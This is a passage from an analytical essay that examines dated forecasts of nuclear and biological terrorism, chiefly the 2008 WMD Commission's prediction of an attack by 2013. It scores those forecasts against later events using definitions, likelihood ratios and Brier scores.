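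Graham may have had other remarks by McConnell in mind. But even complete agreement between the two assessments would be weaker evidence than it seems if the commission had started from the government's own estimate, because the assessments would not be independent. One of the commissioners thought the commission had started from that estimate.

### The letter that might have counted

Henry Sokolski, who ran the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, signed the report but added a statement, *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*. He thought the commission had spent too much of its time on terrorists and too little on states that were acquiring or enlarging nuclear arsenals. He accepted that a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one and did not challenge the 2013 estimate.

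He went further in an interview on 7 January 2009, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. He said the prediction depended on a government estimate that allowed for three outcomes: a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", a nuclear attack, which was "extremely unlikely", or no attack at all. By the letter bomb he presumably meant something like the anthrax mailings, because it would be strange to class an ordinary letter bomb with nuclear weapons.

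If he described the estimate correctly, most of the probability behind "more likely than not" came from an event that could kill one person, which readers would not have guessed. Lieberman opened the hearing by speaking of terrorists who wanted to murder "on a scale previously unimagined". Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, spoke of mushroom clouds before explaining that a biological attack was more likely. Talent gave the example of two attacks that could make the United States lose its war against terrorists. *The Register*, in mocking the report, took the two senators to mean that mass-casualty attacks were coming soon.

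The probability depends heavily on the size of the attack. If small chemical and biological attacks occur at random, at the rate of about seven a decade in Sokolski's own earlier count, the chance of at least one in 61 months is about 97%, and "more likely than not" is true but far too cautious. A forecast that covers both another letter and an attack that kills thousands can be nearly certain if small attacks count, and close to a guess if only large ones do.

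Graham had answered part of this objection before Sokolski raised it in public. At a discussion in Washington on 11 December, he pointed out that, as the report noted, the letters of 2001 had killed five people but had also cost the government and the economy billions of dollars in panic and investigation. An attack of this kind is a national emergency, whatever the death toll. Robin Cleveland, another commissioner, told the senators that an assistant to the television anchor Tom Brokaw broke out in black lesions after an anthrax letter reached him, and that for three weeks Brokaw, with every resource available to him, got only wrong diagnoses.

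But the reply concerns how much a small attack would matter, not whether the public knew that the commission mostly expected a small attack. By insisting that another letter would be a serious matter, Graham also implied that another letter would be enough to fulfil the forecast, which makes the forecast harder to present as frightening.

### Critics of the warning

Jane Harman, a California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism risk, objected to the tone. "It's time to retire the fear card," she said on 2 December. She wanted the government to educate and inform Americans, "not terrify them with alarming details". In the remarks that the Arms Control Association quotes, she did not dispute the probability. Graham told the senators that being open with the public was a key to winning, and the commissioners wrote that they wanted neither to frighten people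 nor to reassure them. In the statement that Kellerhals quotes, the Bush White House called the danger "dangerously real" but did not endorse the commission's probability.

Joseph Gerson, a peace campaigner with the American Friends Service Committee, said in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *WMD Report* that he did not think "anyone can predict with any precision" when such an attack might take place in the United States. The commission's forecast was less specific, covering an attack anywhere in the world within five years. His doubt still applies to the yearly risk, and a forecaster who cannot estimate that cannot estimate the five-year probability either.

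The fullest scientific reply appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 2010, a week after the commission had repeated its warning in a report card on the government's progress. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) summarizes it. The scientists gave three main reasons for thinking the commission had exaggerated the threat. Exercises that ended in catastrophe had often assumed unrealistic values for how a disease behaves and ignored the difficulty of organizing an attack. Government weapons programs and Aum had found it very hard to make and spread biological weapons. And the anthrax in the letters of 2001, which many people took as proof that the scenarios were realistic, apparently came from an American biodefense laboratory whose capabilities were far beyond those of any terrorist.

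The scientists' case that a group like al-Qaeda was unlikely to carry out a catastrophic attack is strong. It is weaker against the forecast as Sokolski explained it, because another insider mailing a pathogen could fulfill that forecast. The commission was at least as worried about laboratory staff as about terrorist groups, and Collins noted at the hearing that nearly 15,000 people in the United States were authorized to handle the most dangerous pathogens. The scientists granted that advances in biology might gradually make biological weapons easier for terrorists to acquire, but they thought this did not justify exaggerating the present danger. They asked for threat assessments that took account of the political, social and technical obstacles.

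### How the wording changed

The scientists were no more careful with the probability than the newspapers, and argued against a stronger claim than the one the commission made in 2008. In the Center's summary, the commission asserts that an attack which "will fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies" is "highly likely" within four years. The summary puts only the first of these phrases in quotation marks, but neither appears in the commission's 2008 sentence.

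Graham himself first changed "more likely than not" to "likely", in the statement that Government Technology carried on the day of release. Most editors did the same. The press list on the WMD Commission's *Newsroom* page includes CNN's "Biological terror attack likely by 2013, panel says", the BBC's "WMD strike 'likely' in five years", and similar headlines from the Associated Press, AFP, the *Washington Post* and *The Hill*. *The Guardian*'s headline, "US report predicts nuclear or biological attack by 2013", left out the probability. Some outlets weakened the forecast. National Public Radio wrote that terrorists "could" use such a weapon, and Voice of America called an attack "possible", both of which would have been true at almost any probability.

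Eighteen months later, some writers stated the forecast even more flatly. Bohon (2010), in *Government Panel Predicts WMD Attack by 2013*, wrote that the likelihood was "high".

The condition disappeared even faster, again with the chairman's help. Graham left it out of his opening testimony to the senators and out of a talk to students the following October, which The GW Hatchet's *Former senators discuss WMD threat at Elliott School* (2009) reported. The Washington Times (2008), however, kept both the condition and "more likely than not" in its story.

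The place and target also changed in the retelling. Reuters reported that the chances of an attack "in big city" were greater, and Fox News specified a "major U.S. city". At the hearing, John Thune, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told the witnesses that many people had been shocked by their main conclusion, that "we would experience some sort of an attack" within five years. He had made the attack certain, dropped the condition, and apparently replaced "somewhere in the world" with "we". Nobody on the panel is on record as correcting him at that point.

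Defense Daily's *Weapons Of Mass Destruction Pose Increasing Terrorist Risk To Nation* correctly gave the probability as more than 50%, but changed the source of the threat to "terrorists and rogue states". This change looked harmless at the time, but if attacks by states counted, the chemical attack in the suburbs of Damascus in August 2013 would have fulfilled the forecast.

### Did it come true?

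The commission never published rules for deciding whether its forecast had come true, so a reader has to choose a definition of the weapon and apply it to the record. Four definitions are plausible. The first is the commission's own, a biological or nuclear weapon of a kind that can kill on a massive scale. The second is broader and includes any biological or chemical agent, however little harm it does. The third requires mass casualties, set here at 100 deaths from a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, though any threshold is arbitrary. The fourth is the definition in US criminal law. Under all four, the attacker must be a terrorist and not a government, since the commission wrote of "a terrorist attack".

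Section 2332a of title 18 of the US Code gives the legal definition of a weapon of mass destruction. It covers weapons that spread poisonous chemicals to kill or seriously injure, involve a biological agent or toxin, or release dangerous radiation. It also covers any "destructive device", a term from firearms law that includes bombs, grenades, mines and many rockets. The section sets no minimum for the damage done, and it criminalizes threats and attempts as well as use. Prosecutors used it against two men whose bombs did not go off properly, one who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with explosives in his underwear and one who left a car bomb in Times Square in May 2010.

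Four sets of events between December 2008 and December 2013 have some claim to settle the forecast.

In April 2013 James Everett Dutschke of Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama, a local judge and Senator Roger Wicker. Wicker's office had publicized the commission's report in *Bipartisan Commission Warns Of Biological Attack By 2013* (2008). In May, Shannon Richardson of Texas sent ricin letters to Obama, Mayor Michael Bloomberg of New York and a gun-control campaigner. Both later pleaded guilty. Dutschke had wanted to frame a local rival, and Richardson had wanted to frame her husband. Prosecutors charged a third person, in Washington State, over another set of letters that May, and nobody died in any of the three cases.

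On 15 April 2013, the same week the Mississippi letters came to light, two brothers set off two pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people and wounding more than 260. Prosecutors charged the surviving brother, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, with using a weapon of mass destruction under section 2332a, and a jury convicted him in 2015.

In March 2013, a chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo in Syria, killed about 25 people. The government and the rebels blamed each other. United Nations inspectors, who had no mandate to assign blame, reported in December that they had credible information that chemical weapons had been used there against soldiers and civilians. A separate UN commission of inquiry concluded in early 2014 that the agent bore the same hallmarks as the one used at Ghouta, and that the attackers at Ghouta had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.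 These findings suggest that the government was responsible but do not prove it.

The attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, came on 21 August 2013. The UN inspectors found "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets carrying sarin, the nerve agent that Aum had used in Tokyo. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, higher than most other estimates, and concluded with high confidence that the Syrian government was responsible. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

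| Event | Commission's own definition | Any biological or chemical agent | Mass casualties | US criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricin letters, April and May 2013 | No, but the nearest case | Yes | No; nobody died | Yes; a toxin |
| Boston bombing, April 2013 | No; ordinary explosive | No | No; ordinary explosive | Yes; a bomb |
| Khan al-Assal, March 2013 | No; chemical | Unproven; culprit disputed | No; too few deaths | Weapon fits; culprit disputed |
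| Ghouta, August 2013 | No; chemical, and a state attack | No; a state attack | No; enough deaths, but a state attack | Weapon fits, but a state attack |
| **Did the forecast event happen?** | **No** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

The ricin letters are the hardest case to classify. Their senders had private grudges and no political cause, but a rule that excludes Dutschke on those grounds might well exclude the anthrax letters, the commission's own leading example. The commission treated those letters as a biological attack, and nobody has shown that the scientist whom the FBI blamed for them had a political cause. The absence of deaths alone doesn't rule out the ricin letters either, because the commission set no minimum number of deaths and Sokolski's letter only "might" kill.

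A better ground for excluding the ricin letters is that the commission confined itself to two kinds of weapon because of their potential to kill in massive numbers. Refined anthrax has that potential even in an envelope, since the same powder could be released into the air over a city. Crude ricin does not multiply or spread from person to person, and an attacker would need a great deal of it to kill many people. Leitenberg makes the related point that extracting it from crushed seeds requires no microbiology. The letters therefore don't fulfill the forecast, but the case is not clear-cut, and a reader who takes "biological weapon" in its legal sense, which includes toxins, could reasonably count them.

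Leaving out chemical weapons made less difference than it might have. Al-Qaeda in Iraq blew up trucks loaded with chlorine in 2007, and Islamic State used mustard agent in Syria in 2015, but both fell outside the five years of the forecast. The only serious candidate for a terrorist chemical attack on that scale during those years is the one at Khan al-Assal, and the evidence leans against terrorists having carried it out.

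The forecast came true under the criminal-law definition of a weapon of mass destruction, but only in a trivial sense. If ordinary bombs count, terrorists in Iraq or Pakistan fulfilled it within days of its publication, and the commission would have had no reason to interview 250 people about it. Prosecutors in Boston used the term correctly for their purposes, but the charge against Tsarnaev doesn't prove the commission right, because the commission had defined the term differently five years earlier.

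The forecast should be judged by the definition that readers could find in the report in December 2008, and by that definition no attack took place by the end of 2013. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, reached the same conclusion six days after the deadline, having set aside the FBI's broader definition and "a few abortive attempts at using ricin".

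## Other dated forecasts and what became of them

The 2008 commission was one of many forecasters to name a deadline that has since passed. Between 1995 and 2018, a president, an ambassador, a former secretary of defense, an astronomer and 85 arms experts also named such deadlines. Graham Allison, who sat on the commission, did so three times on his own.

| Forecast | Event | Place | Deadline | Probability | Outcome |
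|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 1995 | "Acts of nuclear terrorism" | American targets | End of the 1990s | Not stated | Did not happen |
| Clinton, 1990s, as Clarke recalled it | Chemical or biological attack | United States | Between 2003 and 2010 | 100% | Happened if the anthrax letters count |
| Negroponte, 2003 | Al-Qaeda attempts a WMD attack | Not stated | April 2005 | "High probability" | Depends on what counts as an attempt |
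| Business and government executives, 2003 | Major attack, perhaps with a WMD | United States | End of 2004 | "Likely", according to almost three-quarters | Did not happen |
| Perry, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist strike | Not stated | 2010 | 50% | Did not happen |
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack | America, or anywhere in the world | End of 2014 | Above 50% | Did not happen |
| Frist, 2005 | Biological attack | Not stated | January 2015 | "Inevitable" | Happened only if the ricin letters of 2013 count |
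| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any of four kinds of WMD attack | Anywhere | About 2015 | "As much as 70%" | Did not happen |
| Rees, 2017 | A million casualties from bioterror or a biological accident | Anywhere | Start by end of 2020 | Not stated | In dispute |
| Allison, 2018 | Nuclear terrorist attack | Anywhere | End of 2024 | 51% or higher | Did not happen |

None of the predicted nuclear attacks took place. Leaving aside Rees's forecast, the only predictions that arguably came true either did not specify the size of the attack or required only an attempt.

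### Clinton and the anthrax letters

The highest probability in the table comes second-hand from Richard Clarke, who attributed it to President Clinton in *Dick Clarke*, a *60 Minutes* segment recorded in 2000.

Clinton's own recorded words are milder. In January 1999 he spoke about terrorism with two *New York Times* reporters, in a conversation published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999). He said he wanted to raise public awareness "without throwing people into an unnecessary panic", and called it "highly likely" that someone would attempt or threaten such an attack in "the next few years". This was a safe forecast because a threat alone would fulfill it, and hoaxers were already mailing letters that claimed to contain anthrax.

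OODA Loop's *Bioterrorism*, which summarizes an article in *The Times* of London, gives a third version with a shorter deadline. It says Clinton expected an attack on an American city within five years and was spending $2.8 billion to prepare for the consequences. The article seems to date from the autumn of 1999, because it mentions a mosquito-borne virus that had reached New York the month before. Clarke may have been recalling a private remark that was stronger than anything Clinton told reporters, or he may have misremembered "highly likely" as a certainty.

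The anthrax letters arrived in the autumn of 2001, before the deadline in every version of Clinton's forecast. Because he had put the probability at 100%, the forecast was as accurate as possible if he meant any biological attack on Americans, but as inaccurate as possible if he meant one with mass casualties, since none had happened by 2010. The letters killed five people, but this doesn't help determine which he meant, because there is no mention of deaths in the sentence that Clarke recalled.

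The $2.8 billion suggests that Clinton had something much larger in mind, since a government would hardly spend that much to prepare for a few poisoned envelopes. But a forecast should be judged by its wording, and as worded, this one came true. The salmonella poisonings in Oregon were the only well-known biological attack on Americans in the preceding decades, so another within ten years was far from guaranteed. Still, a listener who took "100 percent" as a reason to expect a catastrophe would have been badly misled, and Frist's 2005 forecast of an "inevitable" attack has the same defect.

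### Three deadlines from 2003 and 2004

Negroponte's warning became more specific as others repeated it. In the sentence Mueller quoted from the letter to the Security Council committee, Negroponte warned that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with "a nuclear or other weapon of mass destruction", but named no target. Stigler's (2011) review of Mueller's book *Atomic Obsession* changed this to an attempt to use a nuclear weapon on the United States. No such attempt is known, so a reader who saw only the review would conclude that Negroponte was simply wrong.

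Negroponte's forecast is easier to defend as he worded it. In August 2004, well within the two years, British police arrested Dhiren Barot, an al-Qaeda operative whose plans included a dirty bomb. Barot had obtained neither the money nor the materials to carry them out. Negroponte could be called right if planning counts as an attempt and a dirty bomb counts as a weapon of mass destruction. That reading is generous, but nothing in the letter rules it out.

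Perry's "even chance" reached the public through a column by Nicholas Kristof in the *New York Times* in August 2004. Kristof paraphrased the probability but quoted Perry directly on "racing toward unprecedented catastrophe" and on the failure to do what could prevent it. He explained that "within this decade" meant the next six years. If the risk is constant, an even chance over six years implies a yearly risk of about 11%, considerably higher than the roughly 7% implied by Allison's forecast, from the same summer, of 51% over ten years.

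The shortest deadline came from a meeting of more than 200 senior business and government executives, many of them security specialists, which David Rothkopf described in the *Washington Post* in November 2003. Almost three-quarters thought that the United States would probably suffer a major terrorist strike before the end of 2004. A similar number predicted that it would be worse than September 11 and "might well involve weapons of mass destruction". Rothkopf called them "serious people, not prone to hysteria or panic". No such strike occurred. The 13-month deadline allowed an unusually quick and clear test of the forecast that a major attack was likely, but the test was less clear for the prediction about weapons, which was qualified by "might well".

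### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security. Eighty-five replied, among them Allison, Cohen and the former CIA director James Woolsey. Lugar (2005) printed the respondents' names in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* but did not reveal who had given which answer. He cautioned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll".

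The questions were more careful than most official warnings. Each one defined an event and gave a period of five or ten years.

| Event | Within 5 years: average (median) | Within 10 years: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| An attack "involving a nuclear explosion", anywhere in the world | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| A "major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
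| A major chemical terrorist attack, also with numerous fatalities | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| A terrorist dirty bomb that affects "a major portion of a city" | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

The nuclear question did not mention terrorists, so the 29.2% also covers nuclear attacks by governments, such as one in a war between India and Pakistan. In a separate question, 79% of the respondents thought that terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack if one came. The experts' figure for nuclear terrorism alone would therefore have been somewhat lower than 29.2%, but the published answers are not enough to calculate it. The question required a nuclear explosion, so a dirty bomb would not have counted. Unlike Clinton's forecast, the biological and chemical questions set a threshold of severity, though Lugar did not specify how many fatalities were "numerous".

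People who quoted the survey often missed these definitions. An appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) reproduces dozens of citations of the survey. A paper by Edieal Pinker on terror warnings applied the 29.2% to a nuclear attack on the United States. The environmental group Bellona announced a "70 Percent Chance of a Nuclear Terrorist Act", using the figure for all four weapons together. The Homeland Security Digital Library's blog misreported probabilities of 30% to 40% as a 30% to 40% increase in the likelihood of an attack.

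The combined figures are the weakest part of the survey. Lugar wrote that the answers put the risk of some kind of WMD attack "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He did not explain how he arrived at these numbers, though he noted that the four risks were not independent, so one could not simply compound them. The main report by Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), also called *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, objects that no combination of the averages or medians produces 50% and 70%.

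The medians come close, however. If the four risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be 48% over five years and 67% over ten. Correcting what looks like a misprint raises the second figure to 69%. Lugar gives the ten-year chemical median as 15%, the same as for five years, but by Booker and colleagues' count only 35 of the 80 answers were below 20%, so the true median must have been about 20%. Someone in Lugar's office probably did the calculation he warned against and rounded the results up. If the conditions that let terrorists get one of these weapons would also let them get the others, the combined risk is lower than this method gives, and "as high as" should be read as an upper limit.

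Much of the combined risk comes from dirty bombs, which not everyone classes as weapons of mass destruction. Without them, the same calculation gives a combined risk of a little under 50% over ten years.

Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks in the questions had occurred by the time they wrote. This is clear for the nuclear, biological and radiological questions, but less so for the chemical one. The chlorine trucks that al-Qaeda in Iraq blew up in 2007 killed people within the first five years, though apparently more through the explosions than through the gas. They could arguably count, but the words "major" and "numerous fatalities" in the question suggest something deadlier than a truck bomb with gas added. Of the two Syrian attacks in 2013, the one at Khan al-Assal is of disputed origin, and the one at Ghouta doesn't count because the question asked about terrorists.

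Michael Krepon, one of the 85, checked the five-year estimates in December 2009, months before the period ended. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), he wrote that for those estimates to be valid, 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year". He was too hard on his colleagues, whose average estimate for each of the four attacks was below 30%, so on average they thought each one unlikely. Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because so few of them answered exactly 0%. That is an odd standard, since a person who gives an attack a 10% chance expects it not to happen nine times out of ten.

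Four respondents put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%, and three did the same for a major chemical attack. They were wrong, but Lugar kept the answers anonymous, so the public cannot know who they were.

Booker and colleagues also noticed that answers clustered between 50% and 59%. For a dirty bomb within ten years, about 21% of respondents chose that range, compared with 6% for the range below it and 1% for the range above. Many of the 21% probably wrote 50%, and some may have meant only that they had no idea. Such answers raise the average, which is a reason to prefer the medians.

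The choice of respondents may also have raised the estimates. Carl Bialik, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist whom Baxter and colleagues quote, argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Krepon, borrowing from the political scientist Richard Betts, offered a kinder explanation, that the people interested in such a question are the ones "inclined to be worried about it". Lugar had chosen specialists whose opinions he valued, and he was a sponsor of the main American program for securing Soviet weapons. None of his respondents thought their own country was spending too much on nonproliferation.

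A show of hands from the same months suggests a similar mood. The journalist Steve Coll asked roughly 60 nuclear weapons scientists and terrorism specialists at a conference how many thought the chance of a nuclear bomb attack on American soil "during the next several decades" was negligible, for example below 5%. Three or four raised their hands, according to the column that Mueller includes. But a 5% chance over 30 years is a yearly risk of less than 0.2%, so the others could have kept their hands down while believing in a danger far smaller than Perry's or Allison's.

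### Allison's three deadlines

Allison's warnings span more than two decades. He first forecast nuclear terrorism against American targets by the end of the 1990s, and none occurred. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) he made another forecast, this time with a probability.

Allison's two accounts of the 2004 forecast differ. In the passage Mueller quoted from the book, the event is "a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the decade ahead". In his 2018 article, Allison recalled having written that terrorists were more likely than not to explode a nuclear bomb "somewhere in the world". The later version covers a wider area but a narrower kind of event, since a "nuclear terrorist attack" might also include a dirty bomb.

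The change of place matters more. An attack on America is also an attack somewhere in the world, so the book's forecast is the stronger claim. If half of all nuclear terrorist attacks would hit America, a 51% chance of one there within ten years would mean about a 76% chance of one somewhere. No nuclear terrorist attack happened anywhere by the end of 2014, so the outcome is the same under either wording, but a person who remembers the 2018 version will think Allison missed by less than he did. There is no sign that he meant to mislead anyone. He had campaigned on the subject for years and may well have made both claims.

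Unlike almost everyone else who gave such warnings, Allison bet money on his. He made a number of bets with more skeptical colleagues, his $51 against their $49, that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before 31 December 2014. He would break even on average if the probability were 51%, so offering the bets showed that he put it at 51% or more, while his colleagues' acceptance showed that they put it lower. He lost the bets and wrote that he was happy to lose.

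The bets have merit because they had a date and two parties with opposite interests in the result, and because Allison reported the loss himself. They are weaker evidence of how strongly he believed the forecast. If he had thought the probability was 20%, each bet would have cost him about $31 on average, which a Harvard professor might willingly pay to draw attention to a cause. A bet of a year's salary would have been more convincing.

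Other experts were much less worried. The median respondent to Lugar's survey of 85 experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack by anyone within ten years, which is a yearly risk of about 2%, less than a third of Allison's. Allison was one of the respondents, so he could have learned how far his estimate was from theirs.

The 2004 forecast was also conditional on governments taking no significant additional preventive action. By Allison's own account, they took a great deal. More than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable nuclear material, and operators shut down more than 50 civilian research reactors or converted them to safer fuel. American forces killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. Allison stood by his estimate, though he could have said that the forecast lapsed when its condition failed. He compared the decade without an attack to one toss of a slightly weighted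 coin, and left open whether the world had "changed the odds" or merely beaten them. The bets, as he describes them, were unconditional.

In the 2018 article he set his third deadline, putting the chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists anywhere in the world by the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher". He said this figure came from his gut after he had reviewed "all the pluses and all the minuses". He presented it as a forecast for the decade that began in 2015, as though he were repeating the 2004 estimate.

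Allison's later forecast was more pessimistic than his 2004 one. He dated it to the end of 2017, when three years of the decade it covered had already passed without an attack. To reach 51% in the remaining seven years, the yearly risk would have to be nearly 10%, compared with about 7% in 2004. At the 2004 rate, the odds would have been about 39%. He may have thought the danger had grown. He listed North Korea's growing stockpile, Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons and the collapse of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia after 2014. But he never argued that these outweighed the long list of improvements by enough to explain the increase, and it seems more likely that he repeated "better than even in the next decade" out of habit.

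The end of 2024 came without a nuclear terrorist attack, and so his third deadline passed like the other two.

### A bet that turned on the origin of COVID-19

Nobody has been able to score the most precise forecast in the table. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that one act of bioterror or one "bioerror", an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack, would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Predictors on the site must give an argument and an end date. If someone accepts the challenge, the Long Now Foundation, which owns the site, judges the result and sends the winnings to charity. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted Rees's challenge in 2017, with $400 at stake.

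The terms of the bet covered most of what official warnings leave out. They specified which health bodies' figures would count and that casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. But Rees gave no probability. A bet at even stakes would normally mean that he thought the event more likely than not, but with $400 going to charity he may only have wanted to make a point. Rees (2021) described it as a bet he "fervently hoped to lose" in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with his opponent.

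Pinker had argued that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. He also thought that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees replied that even one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide, and that hundreds of laboratories were studying dangerous pathogens.

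COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties before the deadline. If the virus passed to people from animals, Pinker won, because the bet excluded natural pandemics. If it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, Rees has a strong claim to have won. The Long Now Foundation (2020) wrote that "so far, this hasn't happened" about the predicted event. It dismissed the theory that the virus was a bioterror attack on China but did not discuss a laboratory accident. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to pay but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

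When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts favored an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. To his credit, he did not claim the money, and he and Rees immediately agreed by email to wait until the evidence was clearer. In June 2021 they wrote that the bet "may never be settled".

The evidence has not become much clearer since. The intelligence review that President Biden ordered in May 2021 was inconclusive. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory-related origin was more likely, while other American agencies still leaned towards a natural one. The bet had rules for counting casualties, but none for how much proof of the cause was enough or what to do if that proof never came.

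UnHerd argued that if a bioerror did cause the pandemic, people should listen to Rees and not to Pinker. That would be fair about accidents, but an accidental leak would not weaken Pinker's argument that few people are both willing and able to release a superbug. Rees had a better chance of winning because his prediction covered either error or terrorism, but for the same reason a win would reveal little about the danger of a deliberate attack.

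## What a missed deadline proves

When a deadline passes without an attack, the forecaster has three main defenses. He can say that a 51% chance of an attack leaves a 49% chance of none, and that the world was lucky. He can say that governments heeded the warning and prevented the attack. Or he can say that the attack is still coming and he only got the date wrong.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard all of these from experts whose political forecasts had failed, and he described them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did worse than simple statistical rules that extended current trends. Before some of the events, Tetlock also asked them how probable each outcome would be if their own understanding of the situation was correct,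 and how probable it would be if a rival view was correct. From their answers he could calculate how much they should change their minds afterwards. Experts who had been right became more confident by roughly the calculated amount. Those who had been wrong lowered their confidence much less than they should have, and the ones who accepted the most excuses tended to change their minds least.

Tetlock thought the excuses could be true, since a forecaster may really have been unlucky, but he objected that experts used them selectively and seldom attributed their successes to luck. His list also included the claim to have "made the right mistake", because underestimating the danger would have been worse. Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, made a similar argument when he called the difference between a 1% and a 20% likelihood of nuclear terrorism "relatively insignificant"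 for deciding how to respond. That may be good policy advice, but it can't justify a forecast, because it would apply equally if the forecast were twenty times too high.

### Bad luck

Allison made the best case that the lack of an attack was luck when he defended his 2004 estimate. He asked readers to imagine tossing a coin with a 51% chance of landing heads and getting tails. They could conclude "very little" from this, he wrote, because it would happen 49 times in 100. Two tails in a row would come up about one time in four. Showing statistically that his estimate was wrong would therefore take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack.

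He is right about the usual kind of test. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis only when it gives the observed result a probability below 5%. If every decade has a 51% chance of an attack, the probability of no attack is 5.8% over four decades and 2.8% over five. A critic who used this rule would have to wait until the end of 2054 to reject the 51% figure.

But the coin example assumes what is in dispute. Allison stipulated a 51% chance of heads, and his critics doubted the 51%. When nobody knows how a coin is weighted, a single toss is weak evidence about the weighting, but a reader can use it before there is enough evidence to reject any estimate outright.

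Comparing the forecast with a rival view shows how much the missed deadline proves. The 2008 commission's forecast, taken as 51% in five years, implies a yearly risk of about 13% and a 49% chance of no attack. A skeptic who put the yearly risk at 1% would have given five years without an attack a probability of about 95%. The outcome was therefore about 1.9 times as probable if the skeptic was right as it was if the commission was right, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Someone who thought the two views equally plausible in December 2008 should have favored the skeptic by 1.9 to 1 in January 2014, which leaves the commission's view with a probability of about 34%.

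The choice of 1% makes little difference. Even a skeptic who thought an attack impossible would get a ratio of only 2.04, so one miss at 51% can at most roughly double the odds against the forecaster. For a rival view that people actually held, we can use Lugar's 2005 survey, in which the median five-year estimates were 10% for a nuclear attack and 10% for a major biological attack. If the two risks were independent, the combined ratio is about 1.7 and the probability of the commission's view is 38%.

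Bolder forecasts are much easier to test. In his reply to the skeptics, Allison cited Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who had told Congress that the probability of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% per year. One decade without such an explosion is stronger evidence against Garwin's figure than two are against Allison's own estimate.

| Forecast | Chance of no attack if the forecaster was right | Chance of no attack at 1% a year | Likelihood ratio | Probability left for the forecaster's view, starting from 50% |
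|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission: 51% in five years | 49% | 95% | 1.9 | 34% |
| Allison: 51% in each of two decades | 24% | 82% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Garwin: 20% a year, after ten years | 11% | 90% | 8.4 | 11% |
| Four of Lugar's respondents: 100% in ten years | 0% | 90% | No limit | 0% |

Comparing views this way gives a partial answer early, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against Allison would also take five decades without an attack.

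The years after a deadline can also be evidence. The commission made no forecast beyond 2013, but it thought the risk was growing, so it presumably did not expect the yearly figure to fall. Booker and colleagues found in 2024 that none of the major attacks in Lugar's questions had occurred. If the yearly risk had stayed at 13% from 2009 through 2023, the probability of fifteen years without such an attack would have been 12%, compared with 86% at a yearly risk of 1%. The second probability is about 7 times the first, which is a much better reason to doubt the 13% than the miss in 2013 was.

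Forecasters also use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The commission's 51% scores 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored. The skeptic's forecast of about 5% over the same five years scores 0.002.

The commission's score of 0.26 is not a sign of bad judgment, because a forecaster whose 51% is exactly correct should expect to score about 0.25 on average. If an attack had occurred, the commission would have scored 0.24 and the skeptic 0.90. Brier scores separate good forecasters from bad ones only over many forecasts, and people who warn of catastrophic attacks rarely make more than a few.

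### Several misses, one mistake

A critic might try to overcome this shortage by pooling the forecasts. Perry gave an even chance of a nuclear strike by 2010, Allison 51% by 2014, and the commission 51% for a nuclear or biological attack by 2013. If the three forecasts were independent, the chance that all of them would miss was about 12% even if every probability was correct, and the pessimists as a group would look close to refuted.

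Perry's six years and the commission's five both fell within Allison's decade, so the three misses all reflect the same period without an attack and are not independent.

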